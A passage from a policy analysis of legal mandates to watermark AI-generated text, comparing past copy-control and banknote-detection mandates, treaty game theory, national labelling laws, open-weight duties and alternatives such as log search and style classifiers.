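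Most VHS recorders already reacted this way, so the law mainly stopped manufacturers from designing ones that did not. Congress also barred copyright owners from using the technique on ordinary free broadcasts, so people could keep taping television. Some companies sold boxes that filtered out the pulses, but section 1201 also forbids supplying circumvention tools. In 2006 a court ordered one of these companies, Sima Products, to stop.

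This mandate seems to have worked fairly well while people copied films with cassette recorders, though nobody has a good measure of how much copying it prevented. It did not cover computers that turn analogue video into digital files. A bill introduced in Congress in December 2005 would have required devices that digitise video to comply with copy-control marks, including a watermark, but it did not pass.

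### How the broadcast flag was supposed to work

American stations broadcast digital television unencrypted, and studios feared that viewers would put perfect copies of programmes on the internet. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, adopted a remedy called the broadcast flag. The order, the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), describes a system that works in four steps:

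1. A broadcaster that wants to limit redistribution adds the flag, a short series of bits, to the digital signal. Broadcasters may leave it out.
2. In the viewer's receiver, a component called a demodulator recovers the digital data from the radio signal and checks for the flag.
3. If the flag is there, the device sends the programme only to outputs and recorders that use an approved protection technology.
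4. The viewer can watch and record the programme at home, but the protection technology is meant to stop the recording from spreading over the internet.

The broadcast flag does not scramble the programme, so a receiver that ignores it shows the programme perfectly and gives its owner more freedom than a compliant one. The system therefore needed every new receiver to comply, including television cards for computers, and the FCC set 1 July 2005 as the compliance date for manufacturers. It planned to enforce the rules through the supply chain by requiring demodulator makers to get a written commitment from each buyer either to build the demodulators into compliant devices or to sell them only to others who had made the same commitment.

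### Receivers that would have ignored the flag

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the plan from the start, arguing in its comments on the proposal that people would always find it easy to build or buy a receiver that did not comply (EFF, 2002). In its *FNPRM Comments* (2004), filed after the FCC adopted the rule, EFF listed three gaps it considered more serious. The rule did not cover analogue outputs, even high-resolution ones, or receivers sold before July 2005. It also allowed one kind of digital output to carry medium-resolution video without protection.

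Software made the gap harder to close. A computer with an antenna and a fast converter can demodulate a signal in software, and *Free Software Matters* cited GNU Radio, a program that already decoded digital television regardless of the flag. The rule defined a demodulator as a component or set of components, which EFF read as excluding software. EFF noted that the film industry's draft had expressly named software but that the FCC had not adopted the wording.

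The FCC could have extended the broadcast flag rule to open-source programs, but that would in practice have banned them, because compliant devices had to resist tampering by ordinary users and anyone can change an open-source program. Legislators face much the same choice over open-weight models under the AI Act. If they exempt published weights, people can still use those models to generate unmarked text. If they require a mark that users cannot remove, developers can't lawfully publish weights, because no known mark meets that standard.

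The FCC accepted that no protection scheme is immune to attack, but defended the broadcast flag as a "speed bump". It cited DVDs, which earned content owners a record $11.6 billion in 2002 even though a program called DeCSS could decrypt them. It is unclear how much the encryption contributed to that revenue.

The agency had a better argument about timing. Few households owned a digital receiver in 2003, so a rule adopted then would leave only a small stock of old devices that ignored the flag, while a later rule would leave too many. It is too late to act that early for text, and downloaded weights, unlike a television card from 2004, do not wear out.

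### Why the court struck the rule down

Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the rule. The federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in May 2005, less than two months before manufacturers had to comply. The court based its decision in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (FindLaw) on what Congress had allowed the agency to regulate.

No statute mentioned anything like the flag, so the FCC relied on its ancillary jurisdiction, a power to make rules that support its main duties. This power covers only subjects within the agency's general authority over communication by wire or radio. A television falls under that authority while it receives a broadcast, but the flag took effect only after the broadcast was complete, when it governed what the device did with a programme it had already received. The court concluded that the rule was "ancillary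 to nothing" and therefore outside the FCC's authority.

The organisations also argued that the flag conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had reasoned badly, but the court did not rule on either argument. It did consider how the rule would affect lawful users, because the challengers had to show that it would harm one of their members. A university library in North Carolina was putting short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online, behind a password, for a distance-learning course. Nobody disputed that this was legal, and the court found a substantial probability that the flag would prevent it.

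The decision left Congress free to require such devices. A 1962 statute lets the FCC require televisions to be able to receive all broadcast channels. The agency had used it in 2002 to require digital tuners, and the courts upheld that rule. The reasoning behind the decision has little bearing on the European mandate, because the AI Act itself imposes the marking duty. It would matter to an American agency that tried to require text marking without a statute.

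No receiver ever had to comply with the broadcast flag, so EFF's technical objections were never tested in use. The objections were good, especially those about analogue outputs and old receivers, but the case is not evidence that a device mandate fails in use. Congress considered giving the FCC the power it lacked in 2006 but did not, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011.

The agency had predicted that studios would withhold their most valuable programmes from free television unless something like the flag protected them. The networks kept broadcasting popular drama and sport without it. Some sport has since moved to cable and streaming, but competition for rights explains that at least as well as fear of copying.

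### Encryption in the newer television standard

Broadcasters have since used encryption to get much of what the flag would have given them. The newer American television standard, ATSC 3.0, allows stations to encrypt free broadcasts. A device that ignores the rules could have shown a flagged programme, but it cannot show an encrypted one. Manufacturers therefore need a licence for their products to work with encrypted channels, even though no law requires them to get one.

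The FCC had considered encryption in 2003 and rejected it, mainly because it would have made existing receivers useless. That objection has less force for a standard that needs new receivers anyway. The FCC reported in an October 2025 notice that companies had sold about 14 million of them, in a country with 125 million television households.

The ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body founded by the large networks and station groups, licenses the encryption. SiliconDust's HDHomeRun, the best-selling ATSC 3.0 receiver box on Amazon, has not obtained A3SA's approval, so its owners lose a channel when the station starts to encrypt. A3SA's side cites a chip from a Huawei subsidiary and a missing licence, and SiliconDust replies that A3SA invented the requirements after the fact. Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to oppose encryption. The agency asked for views on whether it should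 regulate encryption and whether it has the authority to do so.

The dispute reached emergency alerts in 2026. In June, A3SA blamed problems with alerts on the way two devices handled the encryption (Winslow, 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). SiliconDust then asked stations to switch encryption off for a national test on 17 November. The broadcasters' association objected (Kurz, 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). Only three services agreed to SiliconDust's request (Radio & Television Business Report, 2026, *Silicondust*).

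The future of ATSC 3.0 is also uncertain. On 2 December, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency was not "all in" on the standard (Tayloe and Daneman, 2026, *Carr*). Broadcasters want the FCC to set a date in 2027 for ending the older, unencrypted standard. They say manufacturers will not commit to new receivers without that date.

AI providers have no equivalent of this move, since a rewriting model needs only text that the customer can already read.

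### Banknotes

Colour copiers often refuse to copy modern banknotes or spoil the copy. Many notes carry a pattern of five small rings, which the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified in 2002 by experimenting with a copier and a ten-euro note. He named it the EURion constellation. Image software uses a different detector. Users noticed within a few months that Adobe's Photoshop CS refused to open pictures of banknotes, and in January 2004 Adobe confirmed that it had added the restriction at the central banks' request. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, then showed that Photoshop's detector did not depend on the rings.

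The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of about thirty central banks and note printers, supplies the software detector. The watermarking company Digimarc developed the technology. Software companies receive the detector as a finished module, without seeing how it works. No general law in the United States or the European Union requires them to install it.

Manufacturers have reasons to include the module anyway. It saves them from designing anything themselves, and hardly any customer needs to scan a banknote. A manufacturer also gains nothing from being known for making the best machine for forgers, and refusing would put it at odds with most of the world's central banks. The module does inconvenience honest users slightly. Some Photoshop customers complained that it blocked lawful artwork, since many countries allow pictures of money that are one-sided or differ in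 size from real notes.

Banknote detection was successfully adopted, but there is little evidence of its effect on forgery. In 2014 the US Secret Service attributed nearly 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the country to inkjet and laser printers, up from less than 1% in 1995. Detection did not end forgery at home, but printers became much cheaper and better over the same years, so we can't tell from these figures how much forgery there would have been without detection. Old notes also complicate the comparison, because the United States first put the rings on the $20 note it issued in 2003 and the earlier designs are still legal tender.

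Banknote detection has the same kind of gap as text marking. GIMP, a free image editor, has no banknote detector, and old versions of Photoshop without one still run. But a forger who gets past the software still has to print something that feels like money and spend it in person, and shopkeepers and banks check notes by other means. The forger also wants an exact copy, which has to include the features the detectors look for, whereas someone laundering an article doesn't mind if every sentence changes.

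### What separates the cases

Four conditions explain most of the difference in how these mandates fared. A mandate works better when few companies make the devices, so that an authority can deal with each of them, and when no general-purpose machine can do the same job. It also works better when the mark guards against something that is already an offence, because the police or a wronged owner then has a reason to act if the mark fails. Finally, the mandate should take little away from honest users, or they will look for a device without the restriction.

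| Case | Few manufacturers | No general-purpose substitute | Separate offence | Low cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital audio recorders | Yes | No, computers | Weak, since home copying was protected | Yes |
| VHS recorders | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, copyright infringement | Yes |
| Broadcast flag | Yes for hardware, no for software | No, computers | Yes, copyright infringement | Partly |
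| Banknote detection | Mostly | Yes for copiers, no for software | Yes, counterfeiting | Yes |
| Text marking | For chatbots, not for open weights | No, any capable chat model | For some uses only | Mostly |

Four earlier cases are too few to prove a rule, and one of them, the broadcast flag, never went into operation. The audio recorders are the clearest warning, because manufacturers complied and the law still didn't cover most of the copying. The banknote case suggests that the availability of a substitute matters less when the act the mark is meant to prevent is a serious offence.

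Text marking has the advantage of few manufacturers only if one counts only chatbots, because a handful of companies supply most of the text that people get from them. Few organisations can train a capable model from scratch, which makes them a little like the makers of demodulators. But anyone can fine-tune a published model and upload the result, and no chain of written commitments accompanies the file.

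Substitutes would undermine a mandate to mark AI-generated text as badly as they undermined the one for audio recorders. A chat model can rewrite text because it can handle language, just as a computer can copy music because it can handle files, so banning models that can paraphrase would mean banning language models. Rewriting services could check incoming text for a watermark and refuse to process marked text, as Photoshop does with banknotes, but they would need access to every provider's detector, and a model on a laptop would not run the check.

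Whether AI-generated text involves a separate offence depends on how it is used. Passing off machine text as one's own is generally not a crime, though a student who does it may break university rules and a freelance writer may break a contract. Fraud is a crime, and American and European consumer law forbids fake reviews, whether a person or a machine wrote them. In those cases an investigator has a reason to pursue the person even if the mark is gone, and removing it could be evidence of intent.

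Text marking scores best on how little it burdens honest users, except for those who have Claude translate their own work and must then explain the mark to an employer. Even they can still do everything they could before, unlike someone whose recorder blocks copying.

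## Coalitions and points of enforcement that could close the gap

Premise 6 is that neither a coalition of companies or states nor a duty on an enforcement point between model and reader can close the gap left by unmarked models. A coalition is hard to form if each member gains by leaving its own text unmarked.

### What a developer gains by not marking

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell competing chatbots, and each decides whether to mark its chatbot's text. The numbers below show each business's value to its owner, including any benefit from readers' greater trust in online text. A's number comes first.

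| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A does not mark** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B marks, A gets 10 by marking and 12 by not marking, because customers who dislike the mark switch to A. If B does not mark, A gets 7 by marking and 8 by not marking. A therefore does better by not marking whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So neither marks and each gets 8, although each would get 10 if both marked. This is a prisoners' dilemma, which is harder to solve than the weakest-link game. In the weakest-link game, players who trust each other have no reason to hold back, but here A gains by not marking even if it is certain that B will mark.

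Now suppose that an unmarked product costs its developer 4, through fines or lost sales. Not marking is then worth 8 instead of 12 if the other developer marks, and 4 instead of 8 if it does not, so marking becomes the better choice in both cases. Any expected loss above 2 would be enough. If a regulator catches only some unmarked products, the expected loss is 4 times the chance of being caught, so the regulator has to catch more than half of them.

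The large chatbot companies cannot easily escape such a loss in Europe, though they can limit their marking to the market where the penalty applies, as OpenAI does. But a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe loses nothing if Europe shuts it out, so it still benefits from leaving its model unmarked.

Most leading open-weight developers also run businesses that a government could restrict. Meta sells advertising, Alibaba sells cloud computing, and DeepSeek runs a chatbot and sells access to its models. A government could let them do business only if they also mark the weights they publish, which the EU does not require. It would not have this leverage over a university laboratory or someone who fine-tunes a model at home and uploads the result.

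### Agreements that enforce themselves

Governments could agree to impose the loss together. The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some such agreements succeed and others fail, mainly in environmental policy. States can refuse to join a treaty or can leave it, and no higher authority makes them comply. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and complying must be in each member's own interest.

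*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the usual model, which has two stages. Countries first decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then choose together how much to do. If a member leaves, the others do less, which punishes the country that left but also hurts the remaining members.

A hypothetical example shows why such coalitions tend to stay small. Suppose ten states can each require their developers to mark every model they publish. A state that does so loses 3.5 units but gives each of the ten states, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5 units, but if all ten act, each has a net gain of 6.5.

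Four states can form a stable group, in which each gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing and would stop, so the state that left would gain nothing. A group of five is not stable. Each member gains 1.5, but a member that leaves gains 4, because the remaining four still gain by continuing. The model therefore predicts that four states will require marks and the other six will benefit without doing so.

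Trade sanctions can change this. Suppose every outsider loses 0.4 from each member's trade restrictions. An outsider facing six members loses 2.4, less than the 2.5 it would lose by joining. Facing seven, it loses 2.8 and does better to join. States still hesitate to join a small group, so the treaty can include a minimum-participation clause, which delays its start until a set number of states have ratified it. If the minimum is eight, no state has to bear the losses of belonging to a small group. Once eight have joined, none of them wants to leave and the last two want to join.

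*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that credible sanctions combined with such a clause may sustain full cooperation, and that members then never have to restrict trade. *Boon or Bane?* (2018) suggests that sanctions help only after a sufficiently large coalition has formed. The example also assumes that sanctions cost nothing to the states that impose them. Sanctions are often costly to those states, and a state may not carry out a threat that hurts its own economy. Eichner and Pethig (2015) found that an embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differ.

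Each additional state that cooperates helps readers recognise more marked text. But nine cooperating states may do little to assure readers that a person wrote a text if a developer in a tenth publishes a good unmarked model.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that an effective treaty must attract members, get them to comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Negotiators who improve one of these usually weaken another. He says the United Nations climate convention fails the third condition. Nearly every country has joined it, and compliance is perfect because it does not require anyone to cut emissions. The EU's Code of Practice on marking has a similar weakness, since its many signatories have promised neither a minimum detection rate nor marks in published weights.

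### Trade bans and free downloads

Barrett's main example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members may not trade those chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. The threat of this trade ban persuaded countries to join, so members did not have to carry it out. The threat was credible because, without the ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened not to comply, members hinted at trade restrictions, and this also worked.

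A similar threat could work for commercial chatbots. If only some states require marks, some customers will move to unmarked chatbots from states that don't. A state that requires marks then has a reason to keep those chatbots out of its market, because doing so also protects its own companies. The EU already applies its marking duty to foreign companies if their output is used in the EU.

The threat works less well for rewritten text. The negotiators in Montreal had also planned to ban trade in products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, but experts found this impracticable and members never adopted the ban. An inspector could find the chemicals in a refrigerator's cooling circuit, but not in a circuit board that a factory had cleaned with them. Rewritten text is like the circuit board, because nothing in it shows that an unmarked model produced it.

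A model's weights are easier to inspect than the text it produces, because an official can run the model and test its output for a mark. But people download the weights for free, so a government has no sale or shipment to stop. It could block the websites that offer them, but its own companies and researchers would then lose a free model, so developers abroad would have good reason to doubt that it would do this.

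The Montreal Protocol also had help from industry. The companies that made the banned chemicals were the best placed to make replacements, and the treaty created a market for the replacements as it closed the old one. AI developers lack this incentive because marking their weights gives them nothing new to sell.

Rich members of the Montreal Protocol paid the compliance costs of poorer ones through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks such payments alone do little to make a treaty enforceable, but make it fairer to threaten countries that could not otherwise afford to comply. The equivalent for marking would be free software that adds a mark, help with training a mark into a model's weights, and a free shared detector. Providing these would cost far less than replacing the chemicals in refrigerators.

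Free tools would be most useful to small companies that run a model on their own servers, since these mainly need help installing the public version of SynthID-Text and running a detector. Free tools would not persuade a developer that wants its text unmarked.

### Duties outside the European Union

A state that cannot influence a model's developer can still regulate the companies that deliver models and text to people. The main laws differ in whom they cover and whether they apply to text.

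| Jurisdiction | Who has duties | Plain text covered? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers, and deployers for some visible labels | Yes |
| California | Large providers; from 2027 also model hosts and large platforms; from 2028 also makers of cameras and recorders | No |
| China | Providers, app stores, platforms, users and suppliers of removal tools | Yes, but the required hidden label is in file metadata |
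| India | Platforms and services that generate content | No |
| South Korea | Companies that offer generative AI | Yes |

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detector. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg confirms that the Act does not cover text, so it does not explain Claude's text watermark.

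The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) is still a useful model for text because it adds duties for companies other than providers. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required disclosures. This applies even to free downloads, which a trade sanction does not cover. Social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for provenance data in content, show users what they find, and avoid knowingly removing it.

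The rule for hosts has two weaknesses. It applies only to what a host does "knowingly", so a host that never tests its models faces less legal risk than one that does. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and device makers, but that clause does not mention hosts. A platform could therefore owe more than $1.8 million for a single violation that continued for a year, while a host that offered one unmarked model for the same period might owe $5,000, depending on how a court counted violations.

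If a legislature extended the rule to text, hosts could test models much more reliably than an editor can test an article. Suppose a host has a new model write 100 texts and runs them through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. An unmarked model would produce about one positive result. A model with a mark so weak that the detector caught only a quarter of its texts would produce about 25. The host could therefore recognise a mark that is too weak to identify most individual articles.

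The host would still have to decide how strong a mark must be. If it required detection in 80% of texts, it would have to reject many fine-tuned models, whose marks are often much weaker, until their uploaders added a new mark. If it accepted weaker marks, people could use approved fine-tuned models to rewrite marked text and make it harder to detect.

California only requires platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, such as C2PA metadata. A similar duty for text would make little sense until the signatories to the European Code make their watermark detectors work together.

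**China.** The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and place duties on more parties than any other law in the table. Providers must add a hidden label to a file's metadata, and in many cases a visible one too. App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling documents. Platforms must look for the hidden label and then add a visible notice at one of three levels:

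- **AI-generated**, if the metadata identifies the content as such.
- **Possibly AI-generated**, if there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated.
- **Suspected AI-generated**, if the platform finds other signs.

The Measures require users to declare AI-generated content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The Measures cover text but only encourage digital watermarks, so a chatbot's answer copied without its visible notice may carry no label. Providers can also leave out the visible label at a user's request if they explain the user's duties and keep records for at least six months.

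DeepSeek and other companies had introduced compliance measures when China's labeling rules took effect, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). But the rules apply to online services, so they do not clearly require DeepSeek to mark the weights it publishes for download.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) reviews the first ten months of China's labelling rules. Providers labelled content, but in ways that suited their business. ByteDance's image service Dreamina gave paying customers pictures without the visible watermark. The company's video service for foreign markets, Seedance 2.0, left watermarks out by default, and people in China could reach it through a virtual private network. Qian concludes that no single country can close this gap, because people can generate content abroad and post it at home.

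Platforms missed a lot of AI-generated content and wrongly flagged some human work. In early June 2026, Qian still found many unlabelled AI videos on WeChat and the social network Rednote, despite repeated enforcement campaigns. One campaign removed 960,000 items of problematic content of various kinds over two months, or about 16,000 a day. Rednote alone receives more than 9 million posts a day, though most presumably break no rules.

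Any law that makes platforms responsible for text risks causing them to flag human writing as AI-generated. When content has no label, platforms use software that estimates from style whether AI made it, supported by human reviewers. Rednote and Weibo users complained that platforms had flagged posts they had written themselves in a popular format. Some digital artists began livestreaming their work to prove that they had made it. Qian points out that people who are wrongly flagged also have a reason to look for ways to avoid detection.

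The Chinese record covers only ten months and mostly concerns images and video. It offers little evidence that adding enforcement points will close the gap, since removal tools stayed on sale even though the law forbids them. It is more encouraging about undisguised content from large providers, which platforms can label automatically when the metadata is intact.

**India and South Korea.** India's rules, in force since February 2026, require labels and embedded identifiers on realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but do not cover plain text. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take steps to check the answer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to indicate that its output, including text, is AI-generated. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government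 said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

### Bans on removing the mark

China's ban on removal has parallels in American bills. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 US and EU bills and laws from 2022 to the start of 2025. Seven would have forbidden people to remove a disclosure. Only one, from Ohio, was limited to people who meant to conceal that the content was AI-generated.

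Without such a limit, a ban could cover research on how durable watermarks are and ordinary activities such as compressing an image or rewriting part of Claude's draft. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that lawmakers can easily separate these cases from deliberate concealment, even with a clause about intent.

A ban on supplying watermark removal tools avoids some of these problems, but a website can get around it by advertising style improvement instead. Requiring every rewriting service to mark its own output would work better, because an authority could test the output without proving intent.

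Responsibility for marking is also often unclear. Of the 43 documents, 26 place the duty to disclose on users and 14 on providers. Fábrega and colleagues observe that one party may create an open model, another modify it, and a third host it. If a law refers only to the "provider", each can argue that another is responsible.

### Whether to bind open releases

The most direct way to narrow the gap would be to require a mark as a condition of publishing a model. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2023) proposes a similar rule, under which a developer would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for a model's output before releasing the model to the public, and then make the detector freely available. The paper's twelve authors include the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

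Their rule would cover the relatively few developers of general-purpose models and leave out the many companies that build products on them. It would not prescribe watermarks or any other method. To account for expected attacks with paraphrasing software, the rule would require detectors to be reliable "in the current adversarial context" and developers to keep up as attacks improved. To limit the cost, small companies could build on open-source detectors, and governments could pay for research.

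Open-source developers would have to comply too. Knott and colleagues concede that enforcement would be harder because copies spread, but they note that most open models on Hugging Face are modifications of a small number of well-known ones. A duty on a few developers could therefore affect thousands of later versions. In a 2024 follow-up, Knott and others added that media and search companies should be required to use the detectors.

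*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) raises the main objection. Developers of open models do not control how people modify or use them, so a duty to guarantee the provenance of whatever a model later produces may be impossible to meet. The duty would also fall harder on open developers, who tend to have less money than the largest closed ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) adds that a developer cannot withdraw access to weights once it has released them. It therefore could not repair a mark that turned out to be weak. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post on AI as Normal Technology by some of the same researchers, goes further and says such duties would amount to "a de facto ban" on open models.

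They consider this a serious drawback, because open models let more people decide how to use AI, increase competition and allow outsiders to examine how models work. Watermark research also depends on open models.

Both sides wrote before most of the work on marking weights. That work shows that the objection is right about some versions of the duty and wrong about others. A mark in the weights can last as long as users leave the model largely unchanged, but nobody can yet promise that it will survive fine-tuning. What the law means by "reliable" therefore decides whether open releases can continue:

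- If a detector has to work after **any modification**, no open model would pass, and the duty would be a ban.
- If it has to work on **the model as published**, many developers could comply at moderate cost. People could still remove the mark by fine-tuning.
- If it has to work on **every single output**, even closed models would fail. Fábrega and colleagues found this wording in every bill that placed the duty on providers, although a model that has been asked for a single vowel has no room for a watermark.

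The middle version seems the most defensible. It would mark the text of anyone who uses a newly published model without modifying it. It would also respect Bommasani and colleagues' point about control, since developers would be responsible only for what they publish. The rule would need careful limits for small research models, which have few users and add little to the problem.

The benefit would come slowly, because unmarked models already in circulation would remain good enough for simple rewriting. It would also depend on where the rule applied. If Europe adopted it alone, developers could publish marked weights in Europe and unmarked ones elsewhere, and Europeans could download the unmarked ones from a foreign site.

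Bommasani and colleagues see the platforms that control reach as a better target for regulation than developers, because they share the view that distribution limits disinformation more than writing does. This argument is persuasive for propaganda but less so for coursework or product reviews, where a single text can serve its purpose without a large audience.

### The three hardest users

Three test cases for these designs are a website that rewrites text, a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own computers, and a state that runs an influence operation.

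| Design | Rewriting website | Firm with downloaded weights | State operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on providers only | Must mark, if authorities can reach it | Often must mark, but breaches are hard to find | Ignores the duty |
| Marks in published weights, checked by hosts | Output marked unless it uses an old or altered model | Same | Uses its own model |
| App stores, platforms and a ban on removal tools | Stores can refuse its app; ban applies if it sells removal | Little effect | Platforms may remove accounts |
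| Free marking code and detectors | Makes compliance cheap | Makes compliance cheap | No effect |

The website is the easiest of the three to regulate because customers have to be able to find it. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, people laundered half of the marked ones and the detector flagged 37% of the AI texts. Suppose 60% of this laundering went through websites, and the websites began to mark their output. If the editor could check for those marks too, and the detector found 80% of them, it would flag about 58% of the AI texts. The share of unflagged texts that are AI-written would fall from 39% to 30%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a model has less choice of words when rewriting, which makes its mark harder to detect, and some customers would move to foreign sites or a local model.

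An app store can put pressure on developers without going to court by refusing apps that don't mark the text they generate. But a service that rewrites text to remove the mark can run just as well on a web page, which needs no store's approval. China could block a foreign page more readily than most democracies would, but even there people use virtual private networks to get around blocks.

For a firm like the marketing agency, marks built into a model's weights would work better than a duty on providers, because they require neither inspection nor the firm's cooperation. If the agency downloads a marked model and uses it unchanged, the text it generates carries the mark even if no one there knows about the law. An agency determined to avoid the mark can keep using an older, unmarked model, but many firms probably wouldn't bother, because their clients already know they use AI or don't care.

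These designs do little about the state, which can train its own model or alter an open one, has no market to lose, and would not honour a treaty that got in its way. But it still needs accounts to publish through, and platforms can act against those without knowing which model wrote the posts. According to Qian, Rednote dealt with more than 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April 2026 because automated accounts threatened the human contact that its business depends on. This gave it a commercial reason to look for them, beyond what the labelling law required.

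## Tracing text without marking every model

Some ways of tracing text don't need a watermark. A provider can store its model's answers and search them, software can check whether a text resembles a model's writing, and an author or publisher can sign what a person wrote.

### Searching a provider's records

Suppose Anthropic kept a copy of every answer Claude gave. An editor could then submit the heat-pump article, and Anthropic's software would search for the most similar stored answer. The laptop model kept the facts in the same order, so the search would probably find Claude's original.

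Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Their software scores the similarity between the submitted text and each stored text, and reports a match if the highest score passes a threshold. They tried two kinds of score. One represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the lists. The other, an older search-engine formula called BM25, counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 did better, probably because even a thorough paraphrase of an article on heat pumps needs words like "compressor" and "refrigerant".

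With a small store of answers, BM25 search found 98% of one model's most heavily paraphrased answers, while a detector for the green-list watermark found 56%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. With stores of 15 million texts, BM25 found 97% of paraphrased book-style passages and 80% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style ones. Search also works on shorter texts than watermark detection does. It performed poorly on texts of 20 tokens, but improved with length until it began to level off at about 50.

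Repeated rewriting makes log search less reliable. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) reports that log search worked after one rewrite but found only about half the texts after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) objects that texts rewritten so often may have lost their original meaning, in which case the search should not match them. Human ratings in the first study suggest that most texts kept their meaning. Depending on the rewriting model, raters judged that 61% to 80% of passages kept all or nearly all their meaning after five rounds, compared with 70% to 92% after one. Someone who can automate one rewrite can automate five, though they would have more to check if they needed every fact intact.

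A larger store also holds more texts that resemble a human one by chance. If each of N stored texts has a small probability q of passing the threshold, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With 15 million stored texts, a false-positive rate of 1% requires the chance that a human text falsely matches any one stored text to be about 1 in 1.5 billion. At the same threshold, a store of 15 billion would produce about ten false matches for every human text. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023, so at one answer per visit it would have generated 15 billion answers in under eight months. The provider therefore has to raise the threshold as the store grows, which causes it to miss more paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged their store from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection fell from 90% to 80% on Wikipedia-style text, but only from 98% to 97%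 on book-style text.

The formula treats the stored texts as unrelated, but real ones cluster around popular subjects. False matches would mostly affect people writing about subjects that many people ask chatbots about, such as novels assigned in school. A teacher could limit the search to the weeks when students were working on the essay, which would leave far fewer texts to compare.

A match also doesn't show who wrote the text first. If a journalist has Claude correct the commas in an article, the log will contain a near-copy that matches the journalist's own draft. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* also warns of deliberate spoofing. Anyone could put another person's article in the log by asking Claude to repeat it.

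Storing ChatGPT's answers is cheap, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that they took up about 5 terabytes a month in 2023, which fits on a portable hard disk. Privacy is a bigger problem, because even a yes-or-no result reveals something about somebody's conversation. For example, an employer with an anonymous complaint could check whether its author drafted it with ChatGPT. Krishna and colleagues would limit access to trusted users such as teachers and cap the number of searches. They also argue that detection could justify overriding a user's request to delete data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

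The EU's Code of Practice gives more weight to privacy and does not accept logging as sufficient by itself. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories that do log must store only outputs, protect journalists' sources, and let users control what is stored and for how long. Someone who wants to hide that an article is AI-generated could presumably use that control to keep it out of the log.

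Rewriting text with an unmarked model therefore weakens log search much less than it weakens a watermark, at least after one rewrite. But if the laptop model writes the heat-pump article from the start, no provider will have a copy in its logs.

### Judging style without a key

A classifier needs neither a key nor a provider's records. Developers of tools such as GPTZero train a neural network on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes. Other detectors skip this training and measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do.

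These tools used to be poor. In Krishna and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPTZero caught fewer than 15% of unaltered AI texts. The best are now very accurate on unaltered text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram with general chat models simply asked to judge each text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Gemini's false-positive rate was therefore about 0.01%, compared with the 1% common in watermark research.

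One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other evaluations found similar results on unaltered text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that Pangram's error rates were near zero on medium and long passages, and that commercial detectors did much better than open-source ones.

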